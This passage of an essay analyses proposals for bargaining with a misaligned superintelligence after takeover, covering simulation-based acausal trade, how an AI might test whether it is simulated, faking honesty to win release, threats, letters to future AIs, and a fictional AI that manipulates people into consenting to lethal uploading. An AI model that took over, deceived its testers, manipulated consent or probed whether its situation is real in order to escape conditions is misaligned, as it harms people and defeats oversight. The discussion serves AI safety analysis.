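Substituting this into the condition above gives $10nq>1-q$. If people succeed in 1% of worlds, each successful civilisation has to run about ten simulations and set aside 100 planets. An AI that maximises expected planets would respond equally well to one simulation with a prize of 100 planets, so several commenters on Matolcsi's post called the large number of simulations a distraction. He agreed that the number made no difference to such an AI, but he would still divide the planets among many simulations, because a less sophisticated AI might be swayed just by how likely it is to be in one.

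Matolcsi accepts that his scheme amounts to acausal trade, in which agents that can't communicate cooperate by acting on predictions of what the other would do. The AI spares people because it predicts that a successful civilisation would pay, and the civilisation pays because it predicts that the AI would spare people in return.

### When an agent has reason to keep a bargain

Soares (2022) argues in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* that a superintelligence would cooperate only when cooperating got it more of what it wanted. Some people who know about acausal trade instead expect a superintelligence to be generous on principle.

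He illustrates this with Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. You can take a closed box, or that box and another containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted you would take only that box. If its prediction is right with probability $a$, taking only the closed box is worth $1,000,000a$ dollars on average, and taking both is worth $1,000,000(1-a)+1,000$. You should take only the closed box if $a$ is above 0.5005. But if the predictor fills the closed box regardless of its prediction, you should take both. Likewise, a paperclip maximiser benefits from being nice to people only if someone's payment depends on its being nice.

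Suppose some people have a paperclip maximiser locked in a computer and offer to release it in exchange for half the universe. Soares thinks it would hack its way out. Even if it couldn't, they would have to release it only if it would keep its promise long afterwards. If they studied it, decided it was 50% likely to keep its promise and let it go, they would also have released an AI that was going to break its promise, and that AI would end up with twice as many paperclips. A dishonest AI would also have reason to fake the easily read mind that an honest one has reason to offer. Soares suspects that anyone able to tell the two apart would know enough about minds to build an AI that treated people well without a bargain.

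He also rejects a scheme in which people use their half of the universe to simulate the AI and give it 1% of the universe for cooperating. The AI would have one universe's worth of paperclips if it kept everything, but only 0.51 if it cooperated.

Matolcsi's proposal avoids both problems. The payment comes from worlds where people controlled AI successfully, so the AI isn't paid with its own property. A civilisation with superintelligent help checks the promise, rather than ordinary people who don't understand the program. He also asks for one planet instead of half a universe.

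The AI still has to believe that the simulation might be real. Soares expects it to recognise the true world, because the true world has vastly more computing power than any simulation inside it. The AI might test for this by factoring an enormous number or seeing how a global stock market reacts to superintelligent trading. This is a good objection to simulations that people could run today, but it is weaker against a civilisation with galaxies of computers that only has to fool a young AI. As a last resort, Matolcsi would put real societies on physical planets under a false sky.

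Matolcsi also relies on the AI binding itself before it runs such tests. Otherwise, an AI that discovered it was in the real world would have no further reason to comply. But permanently restraining itself and every successor is hard, and he concedes that the AI would basically have to solve the alignment problem for itself. He would let it take as long as it needed, and thinks it should want to solve the problem anyway before building something smarter.

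### Whether successful worlds could afford it

Soares's main objection to Matolcsi's version is that successful worlds may be too rare. He uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which the universe keeps splitting into branches. An event with even odds splits a branch into two, each with half the weight. If people would have needed 75 such events to go their way, the branches where they succeed have $2^{-75}$ of the total weight, or about one part in 38 billion trillion. The agent could reach roughly 38 billion trillion stars, so if it valued each additional star equally, it would gain no more than about one star's worth on average, even if the survivors gave it everything they had.

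This can be true even if you think people have a good chance. You might put the chance that the trillionth digit of pi is even at 50%, but the digit is the same in every branch. Soares thinks the difficulty of alignment may be similar. Someone can reasonably be unsure whether our civilisation is up to the task, even if nearly every branch starting from today ends the same way.

Matolcsi replies that the branches needn't split off today. A human civilisation that diverged from ours 200 years ago might have very different prospects and still think of the same scheme. Soares answers that survivors in branches that split off earlier would have many more doomed populations to care about, and less reason to choose ours.

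Soares guessed that the true weight was far below $2^{-75}$, at least for branches containing the same people. A commenter challenged the $2^{-75}$ figure by asking what Soares's own work could achieve. A single quantum event about 35 years ago might have decided whether someone like him was born. If his existence reduces the chance of takeover by even one in 10 billion, that one event could change the chance by trillions of times more than $2^{-75}$. Matolcsi added that if success were as unlikely as Soares claimed, buying bed nets against malaria would be a better use of Soares's time. Soares later said that he was unsure and hadn't thought about it in detail, and that 75 events would very likely be enough starting from 50 years ago.

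The commenter's argument makes $2^{-75}$ look much too pessimistic, but odds of one in 10 billion would still be too low for most versions of the trade. How much the survivors must pay depends on what sparing people would lose the agent, which is mostly delay. Suppose sparing people loses it a share $c$ of the reachable universe, and each successful civilisation pays a share $f$ of its own. The agent gains on average if $qf>(1-q)c$. Matolcsi thinks enough people would contribute to raise one ten-millionth of humanity's future resources. He also allows for aliens expanding towards us, who could take up to one part in 100 million of what the agent might reach for every year it waited. Together with Ord's figures for a universe without such aliens, this gives the smallest share of worlds in which people must succeed:

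| Share of resources the survivors pay | One month's delay | One year's delay | One year's delay with aliens expanding nearby |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One ten-millionth | 1 in 5,900 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 11 |
| One hundredth | 1 in 590 million | 1 in 50 million | 1 in a million |

Ten planets would therefore be far too little for an agent in a hurry. Matolcsi says the simulators should find out how much each AI expects to lose through delay and offer it substantially more.

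Soares also pointed out that the survivors wouldn't know which AI to pay, since one losing world might end up full of paperclips and another full of gold obelisks. Matolcsi proposes simulating the creation of many AIs, so that each kind turns up about as often as it does in reality. If there are 100 equally common kinds, each gets a hundredth of the payments but controls only a hundredth of the losing worlds, so the bargain is as good for each as it would be if there were only one kind.

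For a time, Soares thought this would fail because the survivors would mostly simulate worlds that had never existed, and so waste nearly all their resources. He withdrew the objection after a private exchange in which Matolcsi proposed a bet on it. An AI that can't tell whether it is real or simulated should still accept the offer, and AIs that accept will on the whole control more resources than AIs that refuse. A reader thought Soares had conceded too much, because an AI might be able to tell real histories from invented ones.

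### Whether survivors would want to pay

A person who values planets linearly, as the agent does, would never agree to this trade. The agent gains only if it expects to receive more, $qf$, than it expects to lose, $(1-q)c$, so such a person would expect to give up more than they got back. The bargain works only because some people think that saving everyone on one Earth matters more than filling a few extra planets with happy lives.

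Soares doubts that the survivors would see it this way. He guesses that one big universe would be more than twice as good as two small ones, just as two people can have more fun in one room than alone in separate rooms. A commenter on his essay strongly disagreed, arguing that the gains from adding people fall off quickly once there are more than anyone could know. The commenter would take a guaranteed utopia for 100 million people, including friends and family, over a 1% chance of any outcome, however good.

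Matolcsi says the survivors needn't all agree to pay, because a small faction could do so from its own share if the rest of society let it. But its members might later change their minds. Matolcsi worries that after a million comfortable years he will no longer feel the fear that makes the deal attractive now, so he wants to commit himself in advance. One commenter replied that such a commitment is just one agent yelling at another, like a child resolving to spend any future fortune on comic books. Matolcsi thought an adult might well honour a childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his wealth on action figures.

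Nelson had similar doubts about his own scheme. *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (Nelson, 2012) lists a "credibility gap" among the scheme's weaknesses, since people might lose the desire to keep the promise or fulfil it trivially. His 2007 "Open Promise" was deliberately vague. People would ask a future AI which promise they should have made, then keep that one, as long as it took no more than about a hundred-thousandth of their resources. The vagueness avoids committing them to a bad plan, but the rogue AI would have to guess what they had promised.

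The AI doesn't need to be certain of being paid. If it thought there was a 50% chance that the survivors would keep the deal, they could make up for its doubt by doubling the reward they offered.

### Aliens and distant civilisations

Soares thinks an agent might scan people's brains before killing them and keep the scans, in case it later met aliens willing to buy them. The scans would take very little matter to store. If the aliens were kind, they might run the scans and give the people somewhere to live.

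If the agent met aliens and sold them its scans of people, that would be an ordinary sale and wouldn't require any unusual decision theory. But Matolcsi argues that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, because closer ones would have reached the Earth already. Even if they and the agent set out towards each other now at close to the speed of light, the scans would spend about 50 million years in storage. The people scanned would then depend on the aliens' kindness, and Soares thinks the aliens could well want them for purposes of their own.

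Some commenters on Matolcsi's post suggested a broader arrangement that works like insurance. Civilisations throughout the universe, or in other universes, might each resolve to offer resources in exchange for the survival of any species that lost control of its AI, expecting others to do the same for them. They wouldn't need to be in contact if they all reasoned similarly. One commenter guessed that evolved species control about half of all resources, and that a hundred-millionth of what the AI could expect to own would be enough to stop it killing everyone. On those numbers, evolved species could easily provide enough, and they still could if they controlled only a thousandth of resources.

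Soares expects the premiums to be high, because civilisations that think alike will tend to fail in the same ways. The members might also prefer to recreate lost people in simulations at home, and so give the AI nothing. An AI could also meet the policy's terms with very few resources, perhaps by tossing quantum coins and keeping people alive in such a tiny share of branches that, in practice, they should expect to die.

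After their private exchange, Soares still thought that such schemes amounted to selling people to aliens. He argued that aliens willing to secretly test an AI and pay it two stars for giving one to its creators could instead buy those creators openly for one star and give them the other. He conceded that a "not vanishingly small" share of the buyers might be acting out of obligation to the pool.

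Other agents could make competing offers. Soares imagines a losing world whose AI will make two planets of paperclips if our AI makes one planet of staples. But unless one of two linear agents can make what the other wants with unusually few resources, a swap between them leaves one no better off, for the same reason that a linear human wouldn't give up resources for the Earth. Matolcsi therefore thinks such agents would find it hard to outbid people who care a great deal about one planet.

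He makes the same reply to a commenter who suggested that a victorious AI could run its own simulations that rewarded young AIs for ignoring people. The AI would probably have more resources for simulations than the human survivors, since it wins in more worlds, but it would also have to offer larger prizes than they did. The same commenter doubted that the contest would happen, because a paperclip maximiser judges each policy by how many extra paperclips it produces, and simulating itself doesn't produce any.

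### What the payment would buy

An outsider who wanted to save as many people as possible might not pay for life on Earth, because the payment needed to leave one population where it was could instead save thousands of populations as uploads. If the agent values stars linearly and its industry doubles every year, the earlier estimates of delay imply that it would want about 100 times as much to keep people in shelters as to run them as uploads, and more than 4,000 times as much to leave the Earth habitable.

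Matolcsi's own price list favours bodies:

| What the AI does | What Matolcsi would pay |
| --- | --- |
| Leaves people alone on Earth | 10 planets, less a deduction in proportion to how many it killed |
| Also improves the Earth in ways its inhabitants don't really mind | 20 planets |
| Leaves some human population permanently alive and free | 2 planets |
| Kills everyone but runs their uploads | 2 planets, if the uploads are conscious |

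An agent would have to guess these prices from what it knew of human nature. Soares thinks people can't specify what they want precisely enough for an alien mind to deliver it. Matolcsi considers working out what people want an ordinary prediction problem, much like an AI learning during training which answers people reward. His answer is convincing for a simple request such as leaving people alone, but less so for improving their lives.

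The payment would do little to protect people who were in the agent's way during a takeover. Killing them would reduce the payment by a few planets, but to an agent that values every extra star equally, even one extra chance in a billion billion of winning $10^{21}$ stars is worth 1,000 stars. Matolcsi thinks the agent wouldn't attack Papua New Guinea for no reason, but would use nuclear weapons on the United States if that helped it win. A commenter on Soares's essay thought an AI might well devote a tiny share of its resources to people, but could still imagine it rounding up the survivors and letting them choose between being frozen and being killed.

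The payers may sometimes be unwilling to give an AI what it wants. If it wants to do something monstrous with its ten planets, decent simulators wouldn't hand them over. Matolcsi would offer a substitute, such as 30 planets of robot foxes instead of ten with real foxes for an AI that loves fox-hunting, but he accepts that some AIs might refuse every deal the simulators find acceptable.

### Threats

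In Nelson's first proposal, people would punish a copy that misbehaved by switching it off. He later noticed that the philosopher Adam Elga had discussed a similar case in 2004, in which Dr Evil learns that he may be a duplicate who will be tortured unless he surrenders. Elga concluded that a rational person should surrender, though he wasn't entirely comfortable saying so, and Nelson suspected that Elga himself would not surrender.

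Soares argues that a capable agent would refuse to give in to threats. Suppose it cares only about its own reward, and people threaten to create many copies of it and give every copy a reward of zero if it betrays them. If it is known to give in, people have reason to make the threat, and its copies might get an average reward of 0.5. If it is known never to give in, people gain nothing by creating the copies, and the single original gets a reward of 1. An agent that gave in would also attract threats from everyone else who wanted something from it. People might carry out the threat anyway, out of spite or confusion, but the agent couldn't prevent that by giving in.

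Matolcsi rejects threats as immoral and tries to leave every simulated AI better off than if he had never created it, so even an AI that kills everyone in its simulation gets a server to run on. Offers are harder to tell from threats when an AI mainly wants to survive. He would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor that served people, give it a 50% chance if it only spared them, and at most 25% if it did neither. A 25% chance of survival is better than never having existed, but an AI that takes its present existence for granted might see it as a 75% chance of execution and refuse on principle.

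The same reasoning could be turned against people, because an agent that changes its behaviour to suit distant strangers might do so for cruel ones. A commenter on Soares's essay noted that aliens with a frightening morality might pay to have things done to human bodies and minds. A successful human civilisation known to honour such bargains could also become a target for blackmail. For this reason, one commenter urged Matolcsi to promise only to think carefully about the scheme once the danger had passed. Matolcsi agreed not to commit himself unconditionally, but didn't want to promise so little that his future self could easily talk himself out of paying.

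### Letters to future AIs

Several people have written directly to a future AI, assuming it will read their words. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Alexey Turchin tells the AI that it is probably inside a simulation built to test whether it is benevolent towards humans. He adds that there may be an unknown number of nested simulations, so an AI that broke out of one couldn't be sure it had reached the real world. Part of his case, which he bases on Nelson, is that a friendly AI would test all the young rogue AIs that might have existed. Matolcsi says he published his post mainly to give an AI evidence that people would really pay, and he ends one section with advice on what he would reward.

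A letter of this kind can't prove that its author will ever be able to pay, but it might make one group of simulators seem more likely than the rest. This matters because Soares briefly asks why simulators should reward kindness to people at all, when they might just as well reward an AI for pursuing its own goals skilfully or for filling the universe with tiny corkscrews. Soares calls the idea that simulators want the AI to be nice a fantasy born of "a desire for things to be OK". Matolcsi replies that an AI wondering who would simulate the Earth at this moment in history would naturally think of humanity's descendants, and that descendants who were still on people's side would have at least as much reason to run such a simulation as an AI that had replaced them.

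Even a reader who accepted all this might not act differently. Nelson observes that humans never change their behaviour because of simulation arguments, and suggests that other powerful minds may not either. Matolcsi thinks people are probably in a simulation, but has tentatively concluded that this shouldn't affect what they do because, unlike the AI, they have no clear idea of what their simulators want.

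## What would happen to people who refuse uploading

Refusers are people who decline uploading, or any other conversion, and want to go on living in their bodies. An agent indifferent to people would have no reason to ask for their consent. It would take the land and sunlight that everyone depends on, and people would die whether or not they would have agreed to be uploaded.

An agent that cared slightly about people would have to decide how much to give up to keep those who refused uploading physically alive. By the earlier estimates, sheltering everyone would delay the agent about 100 times as long as uploading them, and keeping Earth habitable about 4,000 times as long. Greenblatt guesses that keeping people physically alive takes between one and a thousand times the resources of uploading them. A commenter thought even a thousand was implausibly low, since the agent could store scans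 without running them. Greenblatt replied that the initial delay matters most, and that the agent has to round people up whether it shelters or scans them.

The number of refusers also affects what they are likely to get. If 1% of people refused, the agent would need a hundredth as many shelters as if everyone did, but leaving the Earth habitable would delay it just as long for 80 million people as for 8 billion. That delay, divided among the refusers, would be more than 400,000 times the delay from uploading one person. So an agent that cares slightly about people is more likely to offer refusers a shelter than to leave them the planet.

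It might also scan them against their will. Greenblatt thinks a slightly kind agent could naturally follow a rule against uploading people who regard it as death, unless there are no better options. The commenter thought that keeping people exactly as they are was a very specific goal, even for a kind agent. I think Greenblatt is right that the rule is simple enough for an agent to have, but the exception gives the agent a lot of discretion, because it would decide which options are better. He attributes about 60% of his case for slight caring to trade and 40% to intrinsic kindness. If trade is the main reason, a refuser's fate may depend on whether the outsiders are trading for living bodies or only for minds.

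*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes brain scanning that nobody can refuse. In its "race" ending, where developers keep competing instead of slowing down, the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Robots then scan the victims' brains and store the copies for future study or revival. The AI treats people who would have refused uploading the same as people who had hoped for it, and both are dead on Greenblatt's definition unless the AI eventually runs their scans.

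### A consent rule in fiction

An agent might instead have a rule against uploading anyone without their consent. *Friendship is Optimal*, a story published online in 2012 under the pseudonym Iceman, depicts the consequences of such a rule. According to TV Tropes, a fan-edited guide to fiction, a programmer called Hanna builds an AI, CelestAI, to run an online game based on *My Little Pony*. CelestAI's goal is to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". It works out how to upload players permanently, which destroys their bodies, and they go on living inside the game as ponies.

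CelestAI is not allowed to upload people or alter their minds without their spoken or written consent, or to coerce them into consenting. When it talks to employees of Hanna's company, it may say only what it believes to be true. CelestAI only has to obey the exact wording of these rules, however sensible they look.

The consent doesn't have to be informed. CelestAI may upload anyone who says the right words, even if they are confused or drunk. It gives Lars, who works for the company, a virtual beer that leaves him surprisingly drunk, and TV Tropes suggests that CelestAI put alcohol straight into his blood to make him easier to manipulate. CelestAI also accepts a young girl who runs away from her abusive mother to an uploading centre.

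The definition of coercion is just as narrow. CelestAI may arrange events so that people choose to upload. When Lars objects that this amounts to coercion, CelestAI replies that its programmed definition doesn't cover it. It also tailors its arguments to each listener, and with David, a lonely student, it dwells on his failures in dating.

The uploads also make life harder for everyone else. People with essential but unsatisfying jobs leave for the game, and Lars complains that his money is becoming worthless. TV Tropes, in a list of the story's frightening implications, says those who stay behind have to watch civilisation slowly collapse. Another of its pages, *Fridge / Friendship is Optimal*, adds that CelestAI never stops asking people to upload, accepts a yes said in anger, and lets one man die instead of giving him medical aid.

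Almost everyone eventually agrees to upload. One man never does, and he dies as the last human on Earth. Shortly afterwards, CelestAI begins to turn the planet into computers, killing all the animals and plants, and then moves on to other stars and galaxies. It never breaks its rule against scanning a person's brain without consent, but that rule didn't protect the last man's doctors, his neighbours or the Earth.

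It also protects only those whom the programmers' definition of "human" happens to include. CelestAI finds one six-limbed alien species that fits the definition and persuades its members to upload. CelestAI destroys other intelligent species for their matter without asking them anything.

The fan commentary explains the withheld medical aid as the best strategy under game theory. That makes sense if one refuser's death frightens others into agreeing, but less sense for a man on his own. Suppose treatment would give him ten more years, and each day CelestAI had a one-in-a-thousand chance of persuading him. He would then have about a 97% chance of agreeing before he died, so CelestAI should let him die only if the threat of death was even more persuasive, or if CelestAI had something else to gain. It does gain from the last refuser's death, which leaves it free to convert the Earth.

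### How persistence wears refusal down

A consent rule can fail without any trickery. If each attempt at persuasion has a chance $p$ of success, the share of people still refusing after $n$ attempts is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $n = 500$, the probability that a person is still refusing is about 0.0066. An agent that asked once a day would have uploaded more than 99% of people within 17 months, leaving about 53 million out of 8 billion. After a little over six years, we would expect fewer than one person to remain.

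The formula unrealistically assumes that everyone is equally persuadable and that each attempt is independent of the last. If one person in ten could never be persuaded, slightly more than 10% would still refuse after 500 attempts. But a capable agent would learn from each refusal, so its chances might improve. Whatever the exact numbers, the agent can keep asking people who refuse, and anyone who agrees can't reverse the decision because uploading destroys the body.

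Limiting how often the agent may ask helps, but how much it helps depends on how persuasive the agent is. The table gives the share of people who would still be refusing after 60 years:

| How often the agent may ask | 1% chance of success each time | 10% chance of success each time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every day | Practically none | Practically none |
| Every month | 0.07% | Practically none |
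| Every year | 55% | 0.2% |
| Every ten years | 94% | 53% |

The designers could also require people to say yes more than once. Suppose the agent must get three agreements a month apart, and somebody who doesn't really want to upload has a 1% chance of giving in on each occasion. If those lapses are independent, the chance of three in a row is one in a million. Someone who sincerely wants to upload would only have to wait two months. This would work well for people who gave in because they were drunk, angry or exhausted, but not for people whose hardship was still there the following month.

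### What would make consent valid

An agent may offer people a better life as uploads, but their agreement means much less if the agent has made their present lives worse to get it. Similarly, a doctor may charge for a cure, but not poison the patient first. CelestAI makes people's lives worse to get their agreement even after they upload. Lars is miserable for his first month as a pony, then asks CelestAI to alter his mind so that he will enjoy being one. He then realises that CelestAI led him to ask for this.

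A ban on manufactured hardship would cover Lars's month, but it would be hard to apply to the collapse outside. Each nurse who uploads makes a free choice, but if enough of them do, the people left behind have no hospital, and the agent can truthfully say that it never interfered with one. Deciding how much of their hardship the agent caused would be nearly impossible, especially if the agent was also the best available witness.

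The designers could avoid that question by requiring the agent to keep refusers' lives above a fixed standard, whoever was to blame for the decline. If 99% of people uploaded, the remaining 80 million would be about as many as live in Germany, but they would be scattered across the world and couldn't keep today's hospitals, power grids and food supply going by themselves. The agent would have to supply machines to do that work. It could easily do so, but a rule that only forbids certain actions wouldn't require it to.

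The standard would also have to last. If the agent may take the Earth when the last refuser dies, it has little reason to help refusers live long or raise children. Setting the Earth aside permanently, even if nobody stays, would remove the incentive to let them die out. Somebody would also have to decide when children are old enough to give an answer that the agent may act on.

Even with all these protections, people would feel some pressure to upload. A refuser's friends and family might upload, and the refuser might follow mainly to be with them. I don't think that makes the choice invalid, since people move abroad for similar reasons. But the agent should have to let uploads keep in touch with people outside, or it could use refusers' affection for their friends and family as another way to press for agreement.

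### The author's later view

Iceman no longer thinks that real AI works like the AI in the story. In *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), he says that image-generating diffusion models just remove noise from an image in the direction of concepts they learned in training, whereas CelestAI generates plans, scores each one against a utility function and chooses the best. The story also includes a crude AI that sees pictures of smiling people and draws the dumbest possible conclusion about what humans want. Iceman took that idea from one of Yudkowsky's essays, and notes that GPT-4 describes what people want quite well if you ask it without leading it.

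Iceman concludes that alignment looks much easier than he and others had expected. *varieties of doom*, an essay that separates several meanings of AI catastrophe, calls his retraction premature. Iceman's point about GPT-4 counts against the AI that misunderstands smiles, but much less against CelestAI, which understands people extremely well and uses that understanding to get their consent. His description of diffusion models doesn't cover systems that developers train by reinforcement learning to finish long tasks.

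The consent rule would also be weak in a system without a utility function. If a company rewarded an ordinary language model whenever a customer agreed to something, the model could learn to flatter, nag or catch people at a bad moment without comparing plans. The story is therefore a poor guide to how AI systems work inside, but it still helps explain what can go wrong when a system is rewarded each time someone agrees.

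### Whether an upload is the same person

Philosophers disagree about whether an upload is the same person who was scanned. If it is, people who refuse uploading give up a very long and comfortable life to keep their bodies, but if it is only a copy, they are refusing a procedure that would kill them.

On the psychological view, which goes back to John Locke, a person continues wherever their memories and character continue, so an accurate upload is the same person. On the bodily view, a person is a living human animal, so a scan that destroys the animal ends the person's life, however closely the software resembles them.

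Copying is a problem for the psychological view. The agent could start two uploads from one scan, and they can't both be you because they would be two different people. Derek Parfit concluded from similar cases that identity isn't what matters. On his view, each copy has everything worth wanting in survival, even if neither is strictly you. But most people would object if the scanner left them unharmed and the operator then offered to kill them because their copy was running well. This suggests that they care about something the copy doesn't give them.

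Some of the story's fans try to avoid the problem with a gradual process in which, according to TV Tropes, the machine moves the brain's neurons into the computer one at a time while the person stays conscious. No single step seems to kill the person, and sleep already interrupts consciousness without ending a life, so the result feels more like survival. A defender of the bodily view can reply that the person still dies, only more slowly.

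Whether uploads are conscious is a separate question. In a discussion on Econlib (2016), a reader asked why replacing brain cells with chips that did the same job should be worse than replacing arms and legs with better artificial ones. That is a reasonable argument that an upload could have experiences, but it doesn't settle whether those experiences would be yours, since a stranger also has experiences.

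Even a very capable agent might not be able to settle whether people survive uploading, because whichever theory of personal identity is correct, an accurate upload would remember walking into the scanner and sincerely report having survived. The dispute may also be partly about what people have reason to care about, and if so, the agent's greater intelligence gives it no obvious authority over someone who refuses.

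Uncertainty doesn't clearly favour uploading. Suppose you could live 50 more years in your body or 50,000 as an upload. If you cared only about the expected number of years, you should upload if you saw more than a 0.1% chance that the upload would be you. At that threshold, you would be accepting what you believed was a 99.9% chance of death, which very few healthy people would do. The same gamble is easy to accept for someone about to die anyway, and many of the first people to upload in Iceman's story are terminally ill. An agent could therefore get more people to accept the gamble just by shortening the lives they would have if they refused.

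### Acceptance on reflection

Greenblatt's allowance for people who would accept an upload on reflection is most reasonable in an emergency. If somebody is unconscious and dying, and only a scan can save anything of them, the agent has to guess what they would want.

The commenter who objected to the allowance worried that the agent might manoeuvre people into a position where uploading was by far their best remaining option, and called agreement in that position "pretty ambiguous consent at best". The commenter also wondered whether a poll could change either side's mind. A poll would show what people think before reflection. That matters if the agent has to respect their answers as they stand, but Greenblatt's definition refers to what they would think after reflection.

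What they would think afterwards may depend on who guides the reflection. Two readers of Iceman's story argued about this in connection with Lars. One held that an AI may offer you facts and arguments, or point out that your preferences conflict, but may not exploit a quirk of your brain, such as by humming a tune that happens to erase a preference. Unlike the tune, an honest argument results in a person who follows from the person you were before.

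The other reader replied that nobody is fully consistent, and that a patient agent could use any inconsistency to change your preferences. By changing them one at a time, using only legitimate arguments, it could turn you into the same person the tune would have produced. If so, almost anyone would accept uploading after one course of reflection and reject it after another. The agent could choose the course that suited it and report that you had agreed.

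Doctors face a similar problem, and they distinguish silence from refusal. They may treat an unconscious stranger on the assumption that the person would want to live. But in many countries they may not give blood to a competent adult who has refused it on religious grounds, even if they are sure that the patient will die and that the patient's beliefs are false. Greenblatt's allowance seems right for people who never had the chance to answer. If it also covered people who understood the offer and said no, refusing would have almost no effect.

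The agent also couldn't justify itself by asking the upload afterwards. The upload would be comfortable, feel like the original person and probably be glad to exist. But it might be glad even if the original had died in terror, so its approval is weak evidence that the agent did nothing wrong.

### Staying human among uploads

Refusers might also live beside a society of people who chose to upload. The economist Robin Hanson describes such a world in *The Age of Em*, where "ems", his word for emulated human minds, do nearly all the work. As *varieties of doom* summarises his account, humans would live off capital they had owned since before the ems arrived, if property rights held up.

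Very fast growth would make it easier for people who refuse uploading to live on their investments. If investments doubled every month and living expenses stayed the same, a person with one month's expenses invested could live on the returns indefinitely. But expenses might rise, because ems would want land and energy too, and rents could grow as fast as the economy. People with no investments when the growth began would have no returns to live on unless someone gave them a share.

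*varieties of doom* doubts that the property rights would last, arguing that posthuman minds wouldn't let economically useless humans keep a disproportionate share of capital when every decision the humans made with it was a bad one. This seems too quick, because humans could keep ownership of their investments and let ems manage them. The more serious danger is that ems would control the courts and the police, and humans would have no way to enforce the arrangement.

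Uploading wouldn't necessarily remove that danger. The same essay suggests that death might one day mean that your mind has become too irrelevant to be worth the capital needed to run it. A poor upload could therefore face much the same risk as a poor refuser, except that someone could also pause, copy or edit the upload.

Hanson told Econlib that, on a scale from 0 for the worst future to 10 for the best, he would rate reaching the age of ems a 5, or a 4.9 if biological humans went extinct a year later. He rated a future in which humans never develop AI and eventually die out a 2. He added that his book was about facts and that his values shouldn't affect how people judged it.

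The blogger who had questioned Hanson replied that human extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened, and that even an infinite number of ems wouldn't make up for it. Hanson answered that a fall from 5 to 4.9 is a huge harm if the total value of the future is huge. That is true, but on his scale, raising the chance of reaching the age of ems from 50% to 52% would still be worth the extinction of everyone who had stayed human. An agent with those values might respect refusers as long as they caused no delay, but sacrifice them for a fairly small gain.

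Other proposals keep the two groups apart. *A Protopian Vision for the Age of Intelligence*, as summarised by Clark in *Import AI 427*, imagines a future in which people have solved alignment and a tax on computing pays for a very generous welfare system. Once uploading becomes possible, people may upload, merge with machines and leave the planet, or stay unaltered on Earth. Powerful machines watch over both the altered and the unaltered.

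This arrangement meets most of the conditions for valid consent. Refusers have somewhere to live and an income that doesn't depend on their work, and industry can grow in space without taking their farmland. But the proposal assumes an AI whose goals already include treating people well. It also leaves people on Earth dependent on machines they can't inspect or overrule, so their children would have the same choice only if those machines kept offering it.

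## Agents that maximise welfare and would still convert people

An agent that sought only to maximise total welfare, meaning how well lives go for those who live them, could still destroy everyone who now exists. It would have reason to replace people with anything that produced more welfare from the same matter and energy.

Let $w_h$ be the welfare that people get from each unit of resource, and $w_d$ the welfare that their replacements would get. If people use $R$ units, and the killing itself causes a loss $L$ through fear and pain, the agent does better by replacing them whenever

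$$R\,(w_d-w_h)>L.$$

The formula doesn't include consent. Killing people who object may make $L$ larger, but the agent can outweigh the increase by producing enough welfare elsewhere.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suppose that the energy needed to sustain one person for a month could run ten digital minds (minds that exist as software) for a year. That is 120 months of digital life for each month of human life. Someone with 50 years left to live would use energy that could support 6,000 years of digital life. If the digital lives were equally good, the agent would spare that person only if $L$ were at least as bad as losing 5,950 good years. Even if the digital lives were only a hundredth as good, they would be worth 60 human years, which is still more than the person's 50.

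The figure of 120 is only an illustration, but Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways in which digital minds could get far more welfare from resources than people do. Computer chips switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might live through thousands of years in one calendar year. Its pleasures could also be stronger, because engineers wouldn't have to copy an imbalance that evolution may have given us, in which our worst pains are more intense than our best pleasures. This imbalance may have evolved because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much.

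Changing the definition of welfare would do little to protect people. If welfare means getting what you want, engineers could build minds whose only desire is that at least fourteen stars exist, which is already satisfied. If it means knowledge, friendship or achievement, digital minds could have more of those than people do. The argument assumes that software can have welfare. If it can't, the agent would have no reason to build digital minds, but it might still replace people with living brains designed to be happier.

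Bostrom, in *Science AMA series*, suggests that an AI devoted to pleasure might fill the universe with hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of resource. It might make computronium, matter arranged for computing, and use it to run euphoric minds. These minds needn't resemble ours. Shulman and Bostrom point out that blind people are just as aware as sighted people, although much of the cortex deals with vision. An accurate upload would include all that visual machinery, so this agent would have little reason to upload anyone.

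### The Milky Way reserve

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers building an AI that works out what is morally right and does it. If the AI concluded that the right action is always whichever produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, it might turn the accessible universe into hedonium. Simulating human brains isn't the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so the likely result is that "we all die". Haggstrom (2014) quotes and criticises this passage in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*.

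Bostrom would prefer a compromise in which the AI leaves the Milky Way to humans, animals and whatever they become. The AI could still turn a hundred billion other galaxies into hedonium, so it would give up about one part in a hundred billion. Ord counts 20 billion galaxies within reach, which would make that share one part in 20 billion.

The amount of welfare involved is not tiny. Another passage from the book, which *nick bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment* reproduces, puts the number of human lives at stake at $10^{58}$ or more. A hundred-billionth of that is $10^{47}$ lives. If $V$ is the value of filling everything with hedonium and $H$ is the welfare that people and their descendants would have in the reserve, a strict maximiser accepts the reserve only if

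$$H>10^{-11}\,V.$$

A strict welfare maximiser would leave the Milky Way to people only if they produced more welfare there than hedonium would. They can't, because hedonium is by definition whatever produces the most welfare. The maximiser would therefore refuse to spare the galaxy, for the same reason that a linear agent with a slight concern for people would kill them to gain 20 more galaxies.

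Haggstrom presses this point against Bostrom, arguing that the hedonium elsewhere is irrelevant because the choice affects only what happens in the Milky Way. If the reserve held $10^{24}$ thriving beings where there could have been $10^{45}$ even happier ones, choosing it would be a far greater wrong than anything people have done. Appealing to the other galaxies would be like excusing a murder because more than 7 billion people are still alive. But Haggstrom admits he shares Bostrom's preference for the reserve.

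Bostrom concedes that anyone who chooses the reserve doesn't put morality first in every case, but he thinks they can still give it great weight. I think he is right, because someone who gives away all but a hundred-billionth of a fortune clearly cares about giving. But an agent that cares in this way isn't a strict maximiser, so the reserve would have to be part of its objective from the start.

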